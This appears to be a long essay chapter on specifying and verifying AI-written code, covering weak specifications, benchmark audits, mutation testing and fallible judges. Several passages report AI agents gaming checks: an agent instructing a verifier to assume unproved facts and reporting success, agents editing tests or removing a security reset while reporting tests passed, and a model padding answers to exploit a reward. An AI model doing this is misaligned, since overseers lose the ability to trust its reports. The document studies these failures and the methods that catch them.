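A function that always returns an empty list satisfies a specification that requires only ascending order, because an empty list has no neighbouring elements to compare. Such a function is also very easy to verify. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay about reducing the guesswork in AI-written code, contains the same mistake. It recommends testing general properties instead of individual examples, but the only property it gives for sorting is ascending order. The empty-list function would pass thousands of random tests of that property, but it would fail the essay's conventional tests, one of which requires 1, 3, 2 to become 1, 2, 3.

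The specification also has to connect the output to the input, L. Requiring the two lists to have the same length is not enough, because a list of zeros would do. Requiring them to contain the same values as well is still not enough, since 3, 1, 3 could become 1, 1, 3. The output has to be a rearrangement of the input, which means that every value occurs equally often in both:

```
count(v, R) = count(v, L)   for every value v
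```

For numbers, these two postconditions allow only one result. Suppose two ascending lists both satisfy the second postcondition. Both begin with the same number, the smallest in L. If we remove that first number from each, the remaining lists are still ascending and still contain the same values equally often, so we can repeat the argument until both lists are empty.

Sorting is harder to specify for records. Suppose a school sorts an alphabetical list of students by grade. Two students with the same grade may come out in either order, because both orders are ascending by grade. If the school wants to keep the alphabetical order within each grade, the specification must also require what programmers call stability.

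Even a specification that fixes the result for every input does not limit the running time, as with the slow algorithms in the Vero benchmark. A verified sort could also copy the whole list at every step and run out of memory on a long list.

The program could also leak information through its running time. Insertion sort takes the elements one at a time and moves each back past any larger ones. On a list of 1,000 different numbers, it makes 999 comparisons if they are already in order and 499,500 if they are in reverse order. Someone who can time the program can therefore learn roughly how close to sorted the list was without seeing it.

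### Common errors in specifications

The table has a small example of each of seven errors.

| Error | Example | Wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint | A sort must return an ascending list, with no other requirement | Returns an empty list |
| Missing edge case | The rule for counting vowels covers only non-empty strings | Returns 7 for the empty string |
| Requirement that is always true | The result must be at least 5 or at most 10 (the author meant "and") | Any program |
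| Precondition that can never hold | The input must be below 0 and above 10 (the author meant "or") | Any program |
| Misread standard | The standard packs data differently at each security level, but the specification uses one method for all | Works at one level only |
| Property never stated | A payment server must carry out every request, but nothing forbids doing so twice | Charges a customer twice |
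| False assumption about the environment | The network delivers every message exactly once | Repeats an old update when a message arrives twice |

Specifications often miss a constraint because they state a similar but weaker condition. One task in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) called for pairs of numbers with no common divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. Another task asked for the best rectangle that satisfied certain conditions, but the same model's specification required only that the rectangle satisfy them, not that it be the best.

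A verifier can accept a program with the wrong specification and give no warning. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote postconditions of different strengths for the same method in separate attempts. Dafny accepted the method every time, although only one of the published examples had the right postcondition.

Leaving out the postcondition has the same effect as writing one that is always true. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often Claude Opus 4.7 left it out when writing Dafny programs using a method from an earlier paper. The tasks came from HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short programming exercises. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. Dafny had checked, for example, that these programs would terminate,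 but it had proved no general statement about their results. This was partly because the worked example in the prompt also had no postcondition and relied on checks made while the program runs.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which rejects any program whose postconditions do not refer to a separately written specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.48% and 14.82% of the programs that passed still failed hidden tests. Faults in the tests or tools could explain some of these failures. But the figures leave out every weak specification for which the model happened to write a program that passed the hidden tests.

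### The audit of CLEVER

Human authors also make these mistakes. CLEVER is a Lean benchmark of 161 tasks adapted from HumanEval, each with an English description and a human-written reference specification. An AI system first writes its own specification from the English description and proves that it is equivalent to the reference. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference.

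Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three agent systems on the CLEVER benchmark: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with Kimi K2.5. An agent that could not complete a proof could report the task as faulty if it gave an argument, such as a counterexample. The researchers identified 80 entries with faulty reference specifications from Claude's reports and their own inspection. The CLEVER team reviewed each finding and accepted them all.

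One more entry had a faulty helper function, bringing the number of flawed entries to 81. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, which had not contributed to the list, between them flagged the reference as wrong in 77 of the 81. The list is therefore unlikely to reflect one model's errors.

In 48 of the 80 faulty references, the trouble lay in how the author had expressed the requirement in Lean. Twelve had missing brackets. Lean applies "and" before "if and only if", so it may group a formula differently from what its author meant:

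```
intended:     A and (B if and only if C)
Lean reads:   (A and B) if and only if C
```

If C is false, the second version is true whenever A is false, so a program can pass by violating the requirement A was supposed to impose. In one entry, −1 was supposed to signal a special case, but missing brackets allowed a program that always returned −1.

Another 15 references confused "if P, then Q" with "P and Q". Consider a function that computes a remainder after division by p. The author meant "if p is positive, the result is the remainder", but wrote "p is positive and the result is the remainder". When p is 0, this is false whatever the program returns, so no program can meet the specification. The opposite confusion allowed wrong programs to meet the specification. In an exercise whose answer is a binary string, the reference treated "the output contains only 0s and 1s" as a condition for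 the other requirements, so a program that returned any other text met the specification automatically.

Other references described the wrong task. One was meant to specify the median, or middle value, of a list, but for lists of even length it specified the midpoint between the smallest and largest values. For 1, 2, 3, 10, the median is 2.5 but this midpoint is 5.5, so a program that computed the median would fail and a wrong one could pass. In an exercise on swapping upper and lower case, the reference required each output letter to have the opposite case but did not require it to be the same letter, so "aBCDE" was an acceptable answer for "Hello". The language model in *Spec-Harness* made much the same mistake.

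#### Proofs against faulty and sound specifications

Claude proved a program correct against the reference in 34 of the 81 flawed entries, GPT-5.4 in 33 and Kimi in 24. None of these proofs should be taken as evidence that the task was done. Some of the programs may still be right, because a correct program can also meet a specification that is merely too weak.

Attempting a proof is better at exposing specifications that demand too much than those that demand too little. Claude completed proofs for 13 of the 17 flawed entries whose type of error suggests a weakened specification, but for only 21 of the other 64 flawed entries. This comparison is rough because Sosso and colleagues inferred from the type of error whether it weakened the specification, without examining every entry.

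A proof that two specifications are equivalent can be valid even if no program can meet either one, because equivalence only requires that the same programs meet both. Claude produced two valid proofs of this kind. They established nothing about whether either specification described the task.

The agents did far better when the specification was sound. Of the 78 entries with a sound reference and no other defect, GPT-5.4 wrote and verified a program for 72 (92.3%), Claude for 70 and Kimi for 53. When the agents worked from their own specifications, Claude completed 151 of the 157 feasible entries (96.2%), GPT-5.4 90.4% and Kimi 75.2%. These later figures depend on the agents' judgement that their specifications were valid readings of the English, although the researchers inspected Claude's work.

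CLEVER's original evaluation, which used earlier models and gave them much less time, reported complete success on only one of the 161 entries. By 2026, the benchmark's faulty specifications were a bigger obstacle to the two strongest systems than the difficulty of finding proofs.

### Security software with 49,280 proved conditions

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a much larger collection of software for secure communication, including encryption routines, several network protocols and a messaging client. AI agents wrote nearly all of its 77,700 lines in SPARK, supervised by a person who wrote none of that code or its proofs. GNATprove, SPARK's verifier, generated 49,280 logical conditions, all of which have been discharged.

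The conditions cover different kinds of property. For the hash functions, the AES cipher and the X25519 key-exchange function, the proofs show that the program computes the specified mathematical function. For most of the remaining software, including every encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, they show only that the program has no run-time errors, such as overflow or access outside an array. An encryption routine that returned every message unchanged could still be proved free of such errors.

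FrodoKEM, one of the quantum-resistant schemes, comes in several sizes. An early step packs the bits of a message into numbers called coefficients, and the agent's version always put two bits into each, which is correct only for the smallest size. GNATprove found no run-time errors, and the routine passed the published tests for the smallest size. Known-answer tests, which compare a program's output with published results, exposed the mistake at the larger sizes.

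Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but the FrodoKEM proofs covered only run-time errors, not how many bits belong in a coefficient. A fuller specification would have caught the error only if its author had read the standard correctly. If the agent had put "two bits per coefficient" into the postcondition, the faulty routine would have satisfied that too.

The second fault was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Its standard derives each encryption key by hashing four items in a fixed order. They include a shared secret K, a hash H of the opening exchange, and a letter X that differs for each key. The agent swapped two of them:

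```
standard:   HASH(K, H, X, session_id)
agent:      HASH(K, X, H, session_id)
```

When the agent's program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the opening exchange succeeded because it depends on H and not on the derived keys, but the first encrypted packet failed. The proofs had all passed because no specification mentioned the order. Testing the program against itself would not have revealed the error, since two copies would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated normally.

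The third gap was timing leaks. Philipp's team required the agents' code to pass two tools that look for these leaks in compiled programs. Passing is useful evidence but not a proof, and it covers only the leaks the tools can detect.

Philipp's fourth case was a limit of the automatic solvers, not a fault in a program. The solvers could not prove two facts, one about byte positions in ML-KEM and one about rearranging bits in AES. The agent proved both in Isabelle.

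The total of 49,280 also depends on which code the verifier examined. Early on, an agent that could not prove its ML-KEM code told GNATprove to assume the missing facts and then reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, agents instead excluded code from verification in many places. Some exclusions are legitimate, such as where a program has to call the operating system, so Philipp relies on human review to identify those that are not.

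### Faults in verified distributed systems

Similar gaps existed before AI systems wrote verified software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers. They found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, three in verification tools, and 11 in or around the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. In more than eight months of searching, they found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

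Messages can arrive twice, so IronFleet's servers tracked which requests they had already carried out. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still verified. A counter on the altered server could go up by 2 when a client asked it to add 1. IronFleet's developers knew the specification allowed this and did not regard it as a bug, because their definition of correct behaviour did not require each request to take effect exactly once. They added a comment to make the limit clear. Other programmers might reasonably have assumed that "verified" included this guarantee.

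The other specification error was in a test program for Chapar. The program was supposed to confirm that anyone who could see a post could also see its photo. But if the post's text was "Uploaded", the program checked that the post was not empty, which was bound to be true, instead of checking the photo.

Another problem was that Chapar's algorithms assumed reliable delivery, but its servers communicated through UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. If a client stored one value and then a newer one, a late duplicate of the first message could restore the old value. The developers replied that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes. They were right about the theorem, but it guaranteed nothing when the assumption was false, as it sometimes was on a real network.

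A bug in Verdi came from an unwritten assumption. When one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, another could crash while listing the requests the first had missed. The function that built the list came from verified code and called itself once for each entry. In Rocq's logic, such a function can call itself as often as necessary, but on a real computer each call uses some of a limited area of memory.

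The absence of protocol bugs is still good evidence for verification. Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs reported in a single year across four widely used unverified systems, although they warn against comparing the totals because those systems are much larger and have far more users. Their explanation is that a verified component can violate its intended behaviour only if the code has a bug and the specification or the verifier has a matching bug that hides it.

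A flaw in the code is unlikely to match a flaw in the specification if someone else wrote the specification carefully. A match is much more likely if one agent writes both from the same misreading of a standard. Training against a weak specification can also produce a match, as when Tan's model learned to return 0 for the cowbell exercise. Having an AI system write both, with no independent check of the specification, may therefore lose some of the reliability that Fonseca and colleagues observed.

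### Which gaps more work could close

People already know how to state many of the missing requirements. A specification can require a server to carry out each request once, or give the order of the items in an SSH key. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their prose and test cases, so that a program with two items in the wrong order would fail verification. He also wants to add a verifier for whole protocols, which could check that an attacker cannot learn a secret or impersonate a user. Software can catch some mechanical errors in CLEVER's specifications, such as missing brackets, before anyone uses them.

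A complete specification may not be worth writing, even if every requirement has a clear formal statement. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself.

In other cases, somebody has to decide what the requirement is. In 13 of CLEVER's entries, the English had more than one defensible reading, and the agents' specifications never matched the reference. One task asks for a root of a polynomial, a value at which it equals zero, and the program has to return a fraction. Some of these polynomials, such as x³ + 2, have no root that is a fraction, so the program cannot return an exact answer. The description did not mention approximation, and every specification the agents wrote required an exact root. The reference accepted an approximation within a small tolerance. A proof assistant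 can show that the two specifications differ, but it cannot determine how accurate the answer needs to be.

Lahiri (2026) asks in *Intent Formalization* how to measure whether a specification is good enough. To prove that every program in S is also in A, we would need a formal description of A, which would itself be a specification that might be wrong. This is not a serious difficulty for sorting, because people agree on what sorting means and can recognise a complete description of it. Many other goals have no such description. Philipp wanted the messaging client's interface to be smooth and visually acceptable, but no proof obligation expressed either quality. A specification could set a minimum text size and a maximum delay after each key press, but a program could satisfy both and still be unpleasant to use.

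## How specifications can be tested and strengthened

Nobody can prove that a specification describes what its author wanted, but people can look for evidence that it doesn't. The most convincing evidence is a wrong program that satisfies the specification, and several methods search for one. Other methods check whether the specification disagrees with another description of the task, such as an English description or a set of tests.

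### Counting the wrong programs that a specification rejects

Mutation testing checks whether a specification rejects deliberately altered programs, called mutants. The score is the share of mutants that the specification rejects, and each mutant it accepts may point to a missing requirement.

The table shows what four wrong sorting programs return for the list 3, 1, 2. It also shows whether each program satisfies three specifications: one that requires ascending order, one that requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, and one that requires both.

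| Wrong program | Output for 3, 1, 2 | Order only | Rearrangement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns nothing | Empty list | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Returns the input | 3, 1, 2 | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| Sorts, then drops the last element | 1, 2 | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Sorts in descending order | 3, 2, 1 | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |

Each requirement alone rejects two of the four programs, and together they reject all four. The programs that pass a requirement are more informative than the number rejected. Both programs that pass the order requirement lose elements, which suggests adding a requirement that forbids this.

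The score depends heavily on the choice of mutants. Without the two programs that lose elements, the order requirement alone would have scored 100%. The full sorting specification is still too weak for the school that wants to keep its students in alphabetical order within each grade, but none of these four mutants would expose the problem. A fifth mutant that reverses the order of students with equal grades would expose it.

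Tools usually make mutants by changing a correct program slightly, for example by replacing a plus with a minus. Some changes don't affect the result. If we replace L[i] > m with L[i] ≥ m in the maximum function, the program sometimes sets m to the value it already has, but it still returns the same maximum. Even a complete specification should accept this mutant, so a surviving mutant doesn't always reveal a weakness in the specification. A verifier may also reject a mutant that satisfies the specification because the old loop invariants no longer fit it, which makes the score too high.

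*Intent Formalization* describes a variant that needs no program, only example inputs with their correct outputs. The specification should accept each correct output and reject altered versions of it. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, but it accepted an empty result for any two lists because it never required the result to include the shared elements. Across the evaluation, these checks exposed three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the reviewers had missed.

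The altered programs or outputs should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems really make. Old bugs are a good source, and DeepMind's team used two to test its specification of Signal's library.

### Proving that a specification allows only one answer

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, call a specification weak if it allows more than one output for some valid input, and strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input. A surviving mutant proves that a specification is weak if the mutant and the original program give different outputs for some valid input, because both programs satisfy the specification. *DafnyCert* uses this fact to produce certificates that anyone can recheck with Dafny.

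A certificate of weakness contains a second program that meets the same specification and an input on which the two programs return different outputs. To find one, the tool mutates the original program, keeps the mutants that still verify, and runs them on generated inputs. In one exercise, the program computes the minimum number of rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too large. The specification required only that the answer not be negative. A mutant that always returned 0 therefore verified, although the original program returned 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

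A certificate of strength contains a proof of this statement, where P is the precondition and Q the postcondition:

```
for all x, y₁ and y₂:
    if P(x) and Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂), then y₁ = y₂
```

The tool writes a small Dafny program that calls the method twice with the same input and asserts that the results are equal. Since a caller can rely only on the method's contract, Dafny can prove the assertion only if the postcondition forces the two results to be equal. The earlier argument that a list has only one maximum was a proof of the same kind.

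Random testing helps find certificates of weakness, but it needs inputs that satisfy the precondition, and these can be rare. If a method requires ten different numbers in ascending order, a random arrangement of them has a 1 in 3,628,800 (10!) chance of qualifying. DafnyCert detects common preconditions and builds suitable inputs directly, which raised the share of methods for which it found at least one valid input from 87.8% to 96.4%.

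Silva and colleagues applied the tool to 3,910 methods from two benchmarks, and it certified 91.3% of them automatically. They wrote four of the remaining certificates by hand, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the other 336 for about $90. Nobody has to trust the agent, because the same validator checked every certificate.

The certificates contradicted 16.3% of the benchmarks' own labels. The larger benchmark comes from *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model wrote both the strong and the weak specifications. Among its files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak. People labelled the other benchmark more accurately, but 19 of its 218 methods had weak specifications labelled strong.

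Mutation scores would have been a poor substitute for certificates in the hardest cases, the 324 methods for which DafnyCert could calculate a score but not find a certificate. Of the 72 strong specifications in this group, 61 had at least one surviving mutant, while 21 of the weak specifications had none.

A weak specification can be the right one. If the school doesn't care how students with equal grades are ordered, its specification should allow any order among them. A strong specification can also describe the wrong task. Requiring descending order is exactly as strong as requiring ascending order, and the only way to tell which is right is to check the request.

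### Comparing the specification with other accounts of the task

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to include the request. It takes an English description, a specification and a program, and makes six checks by comparing each pair in both directions. Dafny checks that the program meets the specification. For the other five checks, GPT-4 reconstructs one item from another, and the system compares the result with the original. In one check, for example, GPT-4 is given only the specification and writes a new program, which must give the same outputs as the original on five test inputs. If the specification for a program that finds the largest element in a list required only that the result be in the list, the new program might return the first element, and the check would probably fail.

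With up to ten attempts at each check, Clover accepted 52 of 60 correct textbook programs and rejected all 240 incorrect variants. Comparing English descriptions was its weakest part, because GPT-4 often overlooked missing or added information unless the two descriptions contradicted each other. Clover also cannot catch a misreading shared by all three items, and the incorrect variants did not include such cases.

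Zeng and colleagues replaced one of these reconstructions with a proof. Their equivalence score requires that the program meet the specification and that the specification allow only the program's output. Suppose a program returns the larger of a and b, but its specification requires only that the result be at least a. For a = 2 and b = 5, the program returns 5, but the specification also allows 2 or 9, so the pair fails.

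This method needs no human-written reference, but a program and a specification can match each other and still fail to meet the request. On a set of newly generated problems, GPT-5 produced matching pairs for only 2.65%, and many of these simplified the task. Zeng and colleagues therefore added a second step, in which one model translates the specification back into English and another compares the result with the request. The low success rate comes from 2025 models, but a stronger model could also produce a matching pair by simplifying the task.

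Other benchmarks, such as CLEVER, require the AI system's specification to be provably equivalent to a human-written reference. This can work well when the request has one natural reading. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) had a model write specifications for 187 competition-style tasks, and Lean proved 180 of the specifications equivalent to the reference. However, *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) notes that a missing proof does not establish that two specifications differ, since the prover may have failed to find a proof that exists.

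The method breaks down when a request has two defensible readings. *Intent Formalization* gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reader would keep a single copy of each value, and another would remove every value that occurs more than once:

```
first reading:    1, 2, 3, 4
second reading:   1, 3, 4
```

An author can write a strong specification for either reading, but the two can't be equivalent because they require different answers for this list. If the reference specification follows the first reading, an AI system that chose the second gets no credit, even though the request allows both. More computation or a better prover would not fix this.

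In the CLEVER audit, no system matched the reference on more than 67 of the 161 entries, mainly because many references were faulty. Ambiguity also contributed. Sosso and colleagues report that a gap between valid and accepted specifications remained even when they had Claude list several interpretations. A benchmark could accept several references, but someone would first have to think of every reasonable interpretation.

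### Proving a task defective before an agent starts

Many coding tasks come with both an English description and a set of tests, and sometimes no program can satisfy both. Coding agents rarely report such a conflict. They often edit the tests or write the expected answers directly into the program. Biyani and Dvijotham describe a task that asked the agent to reset a user's session identifier as a security measure. A corrupted test contradicted the request, and the agent removed the reset and reported that all tests passed.

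SpecGuard tries to find these conflicts before an agent begins work. It takes the description, the existing code and the tests. One agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes an executable specification in Lean. A second agent translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two. If they conflict, Lean checks a proof of this statement:

```
no program f satisfies both the specification and the tests
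```

For example, a description might ask for ascending order while a test expects 3, 2, 1 for the input 3, 1, 2. The specification allows only 1, 2, 3, so a single calculation proves that the test conflicts with it. The agent that writes the specification must not see the tests, because it might change the specification to fit the faulty test.

Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, after deliberately corrupting the tests. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard detected 57.0% of the conflicts and had a Lean proof for most of these (51.1% of all tasks). It wrongly found no conflict in 8.1% of tasks and was inconclusive in the rest. Some inconclusive results were appropriate, because 51 of the corrupted tests concerned behaviour that the description never mentioned. When the same model judged the tasks without formal specifications, it missed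 39.8% of the conflicts.

On the original tasks, SpecGuard raised a false alarm in 6.0% of cases and the judge in 2.3%. When defective tasks are uncommon, even low rates like these can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If 50 tasks in 1,000 were defective and the measured rates held, SpecGuard would flag about 29 of the defective tasks and 57 of the 950 sound ones, so about two in three alarms would be false.

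A Lean proof doesn't rule out a false alarm, because the specification or the translated tests may misrepresent the task. Biyani and Dvijotham inspected 60 successful certificates and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. A certificate is still useful because it identifies a particular test and its expected result, which a person can compare with the description.

They also collected 22 conflicts that arose naturally in GitHub projects. SpecGuard flagged nine, missed one and was inconclusive on twelve. The sample is small, but it suggests the method has some value outside artificial examples.

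### Specifications for real software issues

In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) combined several of these methods to write specifications for the 500 Python issues that also served as training tasks for the partial-credit model. The issues come from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. The issue reports are often vague, and the code to be changed may depend on a large part of the project.

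In one report, a plotting library cuts off part of a histogram. The formal specification requires a box that contains every point and has at least one point touching each of its four sides. These requirements are the two postconditions of the maximum function, that no element exceeds the result and that some element equals it, applied in four directions.

An agent builds such a specification from the report, the faulty code, the correct fix and the tests that the fix must pass. It models only the code that changes. For each unchanged function that this code calls, the agent writes an axiom describing the properties the proof needs. The system tests each axiom by running the real function on random and hand-picked inputs, and sends the axiom back for revision if any result violates it.

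The specification must then pass several checks. The corrected code must pass verification, while the original faulty code and most mutants with one changed operator must fail. Language models then search for inputs on which the specification disagrees with the corrected project, which would show that the specification is too strict, and for wrong programs that still pass verification, which would show that it is too weak. Another check compares the formal model of the fix with the real code on at least 100,000 generated inputs.

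This process does not suit every change. The researchers applied it to 266 tasks from a harder benchmark, and it worked for 242. In 22 of the other 24, the fix had no effect that preconditions and postconditions could describe. Most of these fixes only renamed or moved code.

#### What a correct specification is worth

Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 different amounts of help and ran its patches against tests it could not see. The ranges in the table cover three verification tools.

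| What the agent received | Patches that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue and the project | 85.0% |
| The same, with a verifier and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The issue and the location of the fix | 88.2% |
| The issue, a verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

A correct specification raised the success rate by about ten percentage points. Some of this gain came from showing the agent where to make the change, but the specification still raised the rate by 6.9 points more than the location alone did. The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because the agent that prepared the specification had seen the correct fix and the hidden tests, which are not available to someone specifying a repair before it exists.

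Writing its own specification gave the agent no clear benefit. It could usually prove that its program met the specification, but both came from the same understanding of the issue. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues had the model write only specifications, each with a program to show that it could be met. Only 56% passed an audit by language models. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was covering only part of the required behaviour. The functions they did cover were usually well specified, and only 3.9% of the specifications let a buggy version of those functions pass verification.

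When the agent wrote both the specification and the patch, 92% of the specifications failed the audit if the patch was unsuccessful, compared with 51% if it was successful. The bad specifications may not have caused the failures, since a difficult issue makes both harder to write.

#### What the hidden tests missed

An audit measured how much the hidden tests missed by having language models write new tests for the patches that had passed. A new test counted against a patch only if the patch failed it and the known correct fix passed it. The audit overturned nearly a third of the passing patches, which lowered the success rate from 85.0% to 58.2%.

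Ma and colleagues summarise this result as showing that hidden tests miss about a quarter of the defects that verification catches, but the figure is a share of tasks, not of defects, and additional tests rather than proofs exposed the defects. Some of the patches may also have differed from the official fix only in ways the report left open. The result is good evidence that passing a project's tests is a weak guarantee, but it does not measure how many of these defects a proof would have caught.

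Agents given a correct formal specification lost only 0.9 points on average when they also had to supply a verified version of the fix that matched the patch. Agents given a structured English specification passed the hidden tests on 97.8% of tasks, but only 80.0% passed the audit with new tests. The comparison favours formal specifications, but it is uneven because the two groups faced different additional checks.

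### Translating intentions into checkable statements

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, uses the term intent formalization for the broader programme of automatically translating what a user wants into statements that software can check. The simplest such statement is a single example of an input and its correct output. Assertions that run with the program cover more cases, and specifications in languages such as Dafny allow proofs about every input. The most complete specifications, written in specialised languages, let a compiler generate the program. The 3DGen system, for example, has translated prose standards into such a language and produced verified parsers for 20 network data formats.

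A team can choose how much of this effort to put into a project. The TiCoder system uses examples to clarify a request written in English. It generates several candidate programs and tests, looks for inputs on which the programs give different results, and shows the user a proposed result to accept or reject. If the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, the user might see [2, 2] as the proposed result for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. Rejecting it makes clear that the result should not contain repeats, and the system discards the programs that keep them.

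In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. The method can also miss a misunderstanding if every candidate program is based on the same misreading of the request, because the programs then don't differ on that point and TiCoder doesn't prompt the user to clarify it.

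Larger programs are harder to specify. A request such as "add caching" describes a change to existing behaviour, so its specification has to cover what must stay the same as well as what must change. *Intent Formalization* also reports that researchers still need better ways to specify programs that run several operations at once or have effects beyond their return value.

### Who writes the specification, and who checks it

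The person who wants a program usually knows the most about its purpose but may be unable to read a specification written in formal logic. A verification expert can read it but may not know the business or the users. A language model can draft a specification quickly, but it has to guess whatever the request leaves out.

Specifications written by people can also be faulty. Zeng and colleagues and an earlier review by the Clover team together found faults in 14 of 50 expert-written Dafny examples. It therefore seems sensible to let a model write the first draft and use mutation and strength proofs to find mechanical errors. The user can then decide specific cases where the draft and other plausible readings give different answers, and an expert can check that the formal definitions match those decisions. A few approved examples may be enough for a small internal tool, but experts need to review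 the full specification for a cryptographic library.

If one AI system writes the specification, the program and the proof, the check can become circular. Suppose the user wants to keep one copy of each repeated value, but the system interprets the request as removing repeated values altogether. It writes a complete specification of this interpretation and proves that the program meets it. The specification rejects every mutant that behaves differently and allows only one answer for each input, so tests of its completeness would not reveal the mistake. Translating it back into English may not help either, because "removes duplicates" describes both interpretations. The user would notice the mistake at once on seeing the program turn 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 3, 4.

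A second AI system can help if it doesn't make the same mistake as the first. Separating the roles only partly prevents this. SpecGuard hides the tests from the agent that writes the specification, so that agent can't copy an error from them. But the same underlying model performs all three roles, and it may misread the description and the tests in the same way.

Because the specification must stay fixed while the system works, a person should approve it before the system starts on the program, and approve any later change to it.

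## Why open-ended tasks are harder to oversee

Once a person has approved a specification, a proof checker can test any number of programs against it without further help. Most work people give to AI systems has no such specification. Nobody can state in logic what makes a business plan sound or a biography fair, so a person has to judge each answer.

A task is checkable if passing a mechanical test guarantees that the answer meets the goal, whoever produced it. A task is open-ended if there is no agreed test of this kind, so people, or models standing in for them, have to judge the result.

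### What a search does to a judge's mistakes

Let T be the set of right answers to a task, and let C be a program that accepts or rejects answers. C is sound if

```
for every answer y:   if C accepts y, then y is in T
```

This statement does not depend on how y was produced, so y is in T even if a model tried a billion variations until one passed.

With a fallible judge, we get only a probability, and it depends on who submits the answers and how. If a fraction p of the submitted answers are right, and the judge accepts a fraction a of the right answers and a fraction e of the wrong ones, then

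```
share of accepted answers that are right  =  p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·e)
```

If 0.1% of a model's attempts at a hard task are right, a judge who accepts every right answer and only 1% of the wrong ones will still accept mostly wrong answers. Of 100,000 attempts, 100 are right and 99,900 are wrong. The judge accepts all 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. With a sound checker, every accepted answer is right. Such a checker may reject some right answers, but that only wastes effort.

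The same judge seems excellent on easier tasks. About 92% of the answers it accepts are right when 10% of attempts are right, but this falls to 1% when only 0.01% of attempts are right. Testing the judge only on easy tasks would therefore greatly overstate its reliability on hard ones. For 99% of accepted answers to be right when 0.1% of attempts are, the judge could accept no more than about one in every 100,000 wrong answers.

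A second judge helps a lot if the two make unrelated mistakes. If each independently accepts 1% of wrong answers, only about ten of the 99,900 pass both, and 91% of the accepted answers are right. But an answer that looks convincing to one judge will often look convincing to another, just as two proof checkers can share a bug.

Many judges give a score instead of a verdict, and the user keeps the highest-scoring of many attempts. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score among 1,000 attempts is then about 4.6 on average, but only half of that is quality, and the rest is the judge's error. The user still gets a much better answer than a typical attempt, with an average true quality of about 2.3.

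Training the system on the scores can make things worse, because it can learn which mistakes raise them. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in a setting where they could also calculate the true score. A small language model had to cite the features of a request that explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked it. With ten features, there were 124,416 possible requests, few enough for software to work out the real reasons for every decision. The exact reward was based on precision (the share of the cited features that mattered) and recall (the share of the necessary features that the model cited).

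The researchers also trained the model on several degraded versions of this reward. One rewarded the model for citing enough features to determine the decision, with no penalty for citing irrelevant ones. If three features determine a decision and the model cites those three and five others, the degraded reward is 1, the maximum. But precision is only 3/8, so even with perfect recall the exact score is 2 × 0.375 × 1 / (0.375 + 1) ≈ 0.55.

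The model learned to pad its explanations in this way. After 150 updates, its degraded reward on programs it had not seen in training reached 0.940, but its exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward from the same starting point raised the exact score to 0.871 on average.

Some flawed judges did much less damage. Random errors in reading the explanations weakened the training but did not lead to padding. Using a language model as the judge did no measurable harm, because its errors mostly preserved the ranking of the answers. But these were short runs with models of about four billion parameters, and a stronger model might find weaknesses in the judge that these models missed. The reward that ignored padding caused harm in all ten replication runs, but the amount varied too much for the original figure to be reliable.

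### How much of the goal a check captures

Most tasks are partly checkable and partly open-ended. The table orders some common kinds of work by how much of the goal an automatic check covers.

| Task | Automatic check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a short, agreed statement | Proof checker | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Verified code | Proof checker | Whether the specification includes everything that matters |
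| Code judged by tests | Test suite | How the program behaves on all other inputs |
| Empirical research with a metric | The metric | Whether the metric measures the right thing, and whether the conclusions follow |
| Conceptual research and advice | None | Everything |

#### A proof that nobody can read

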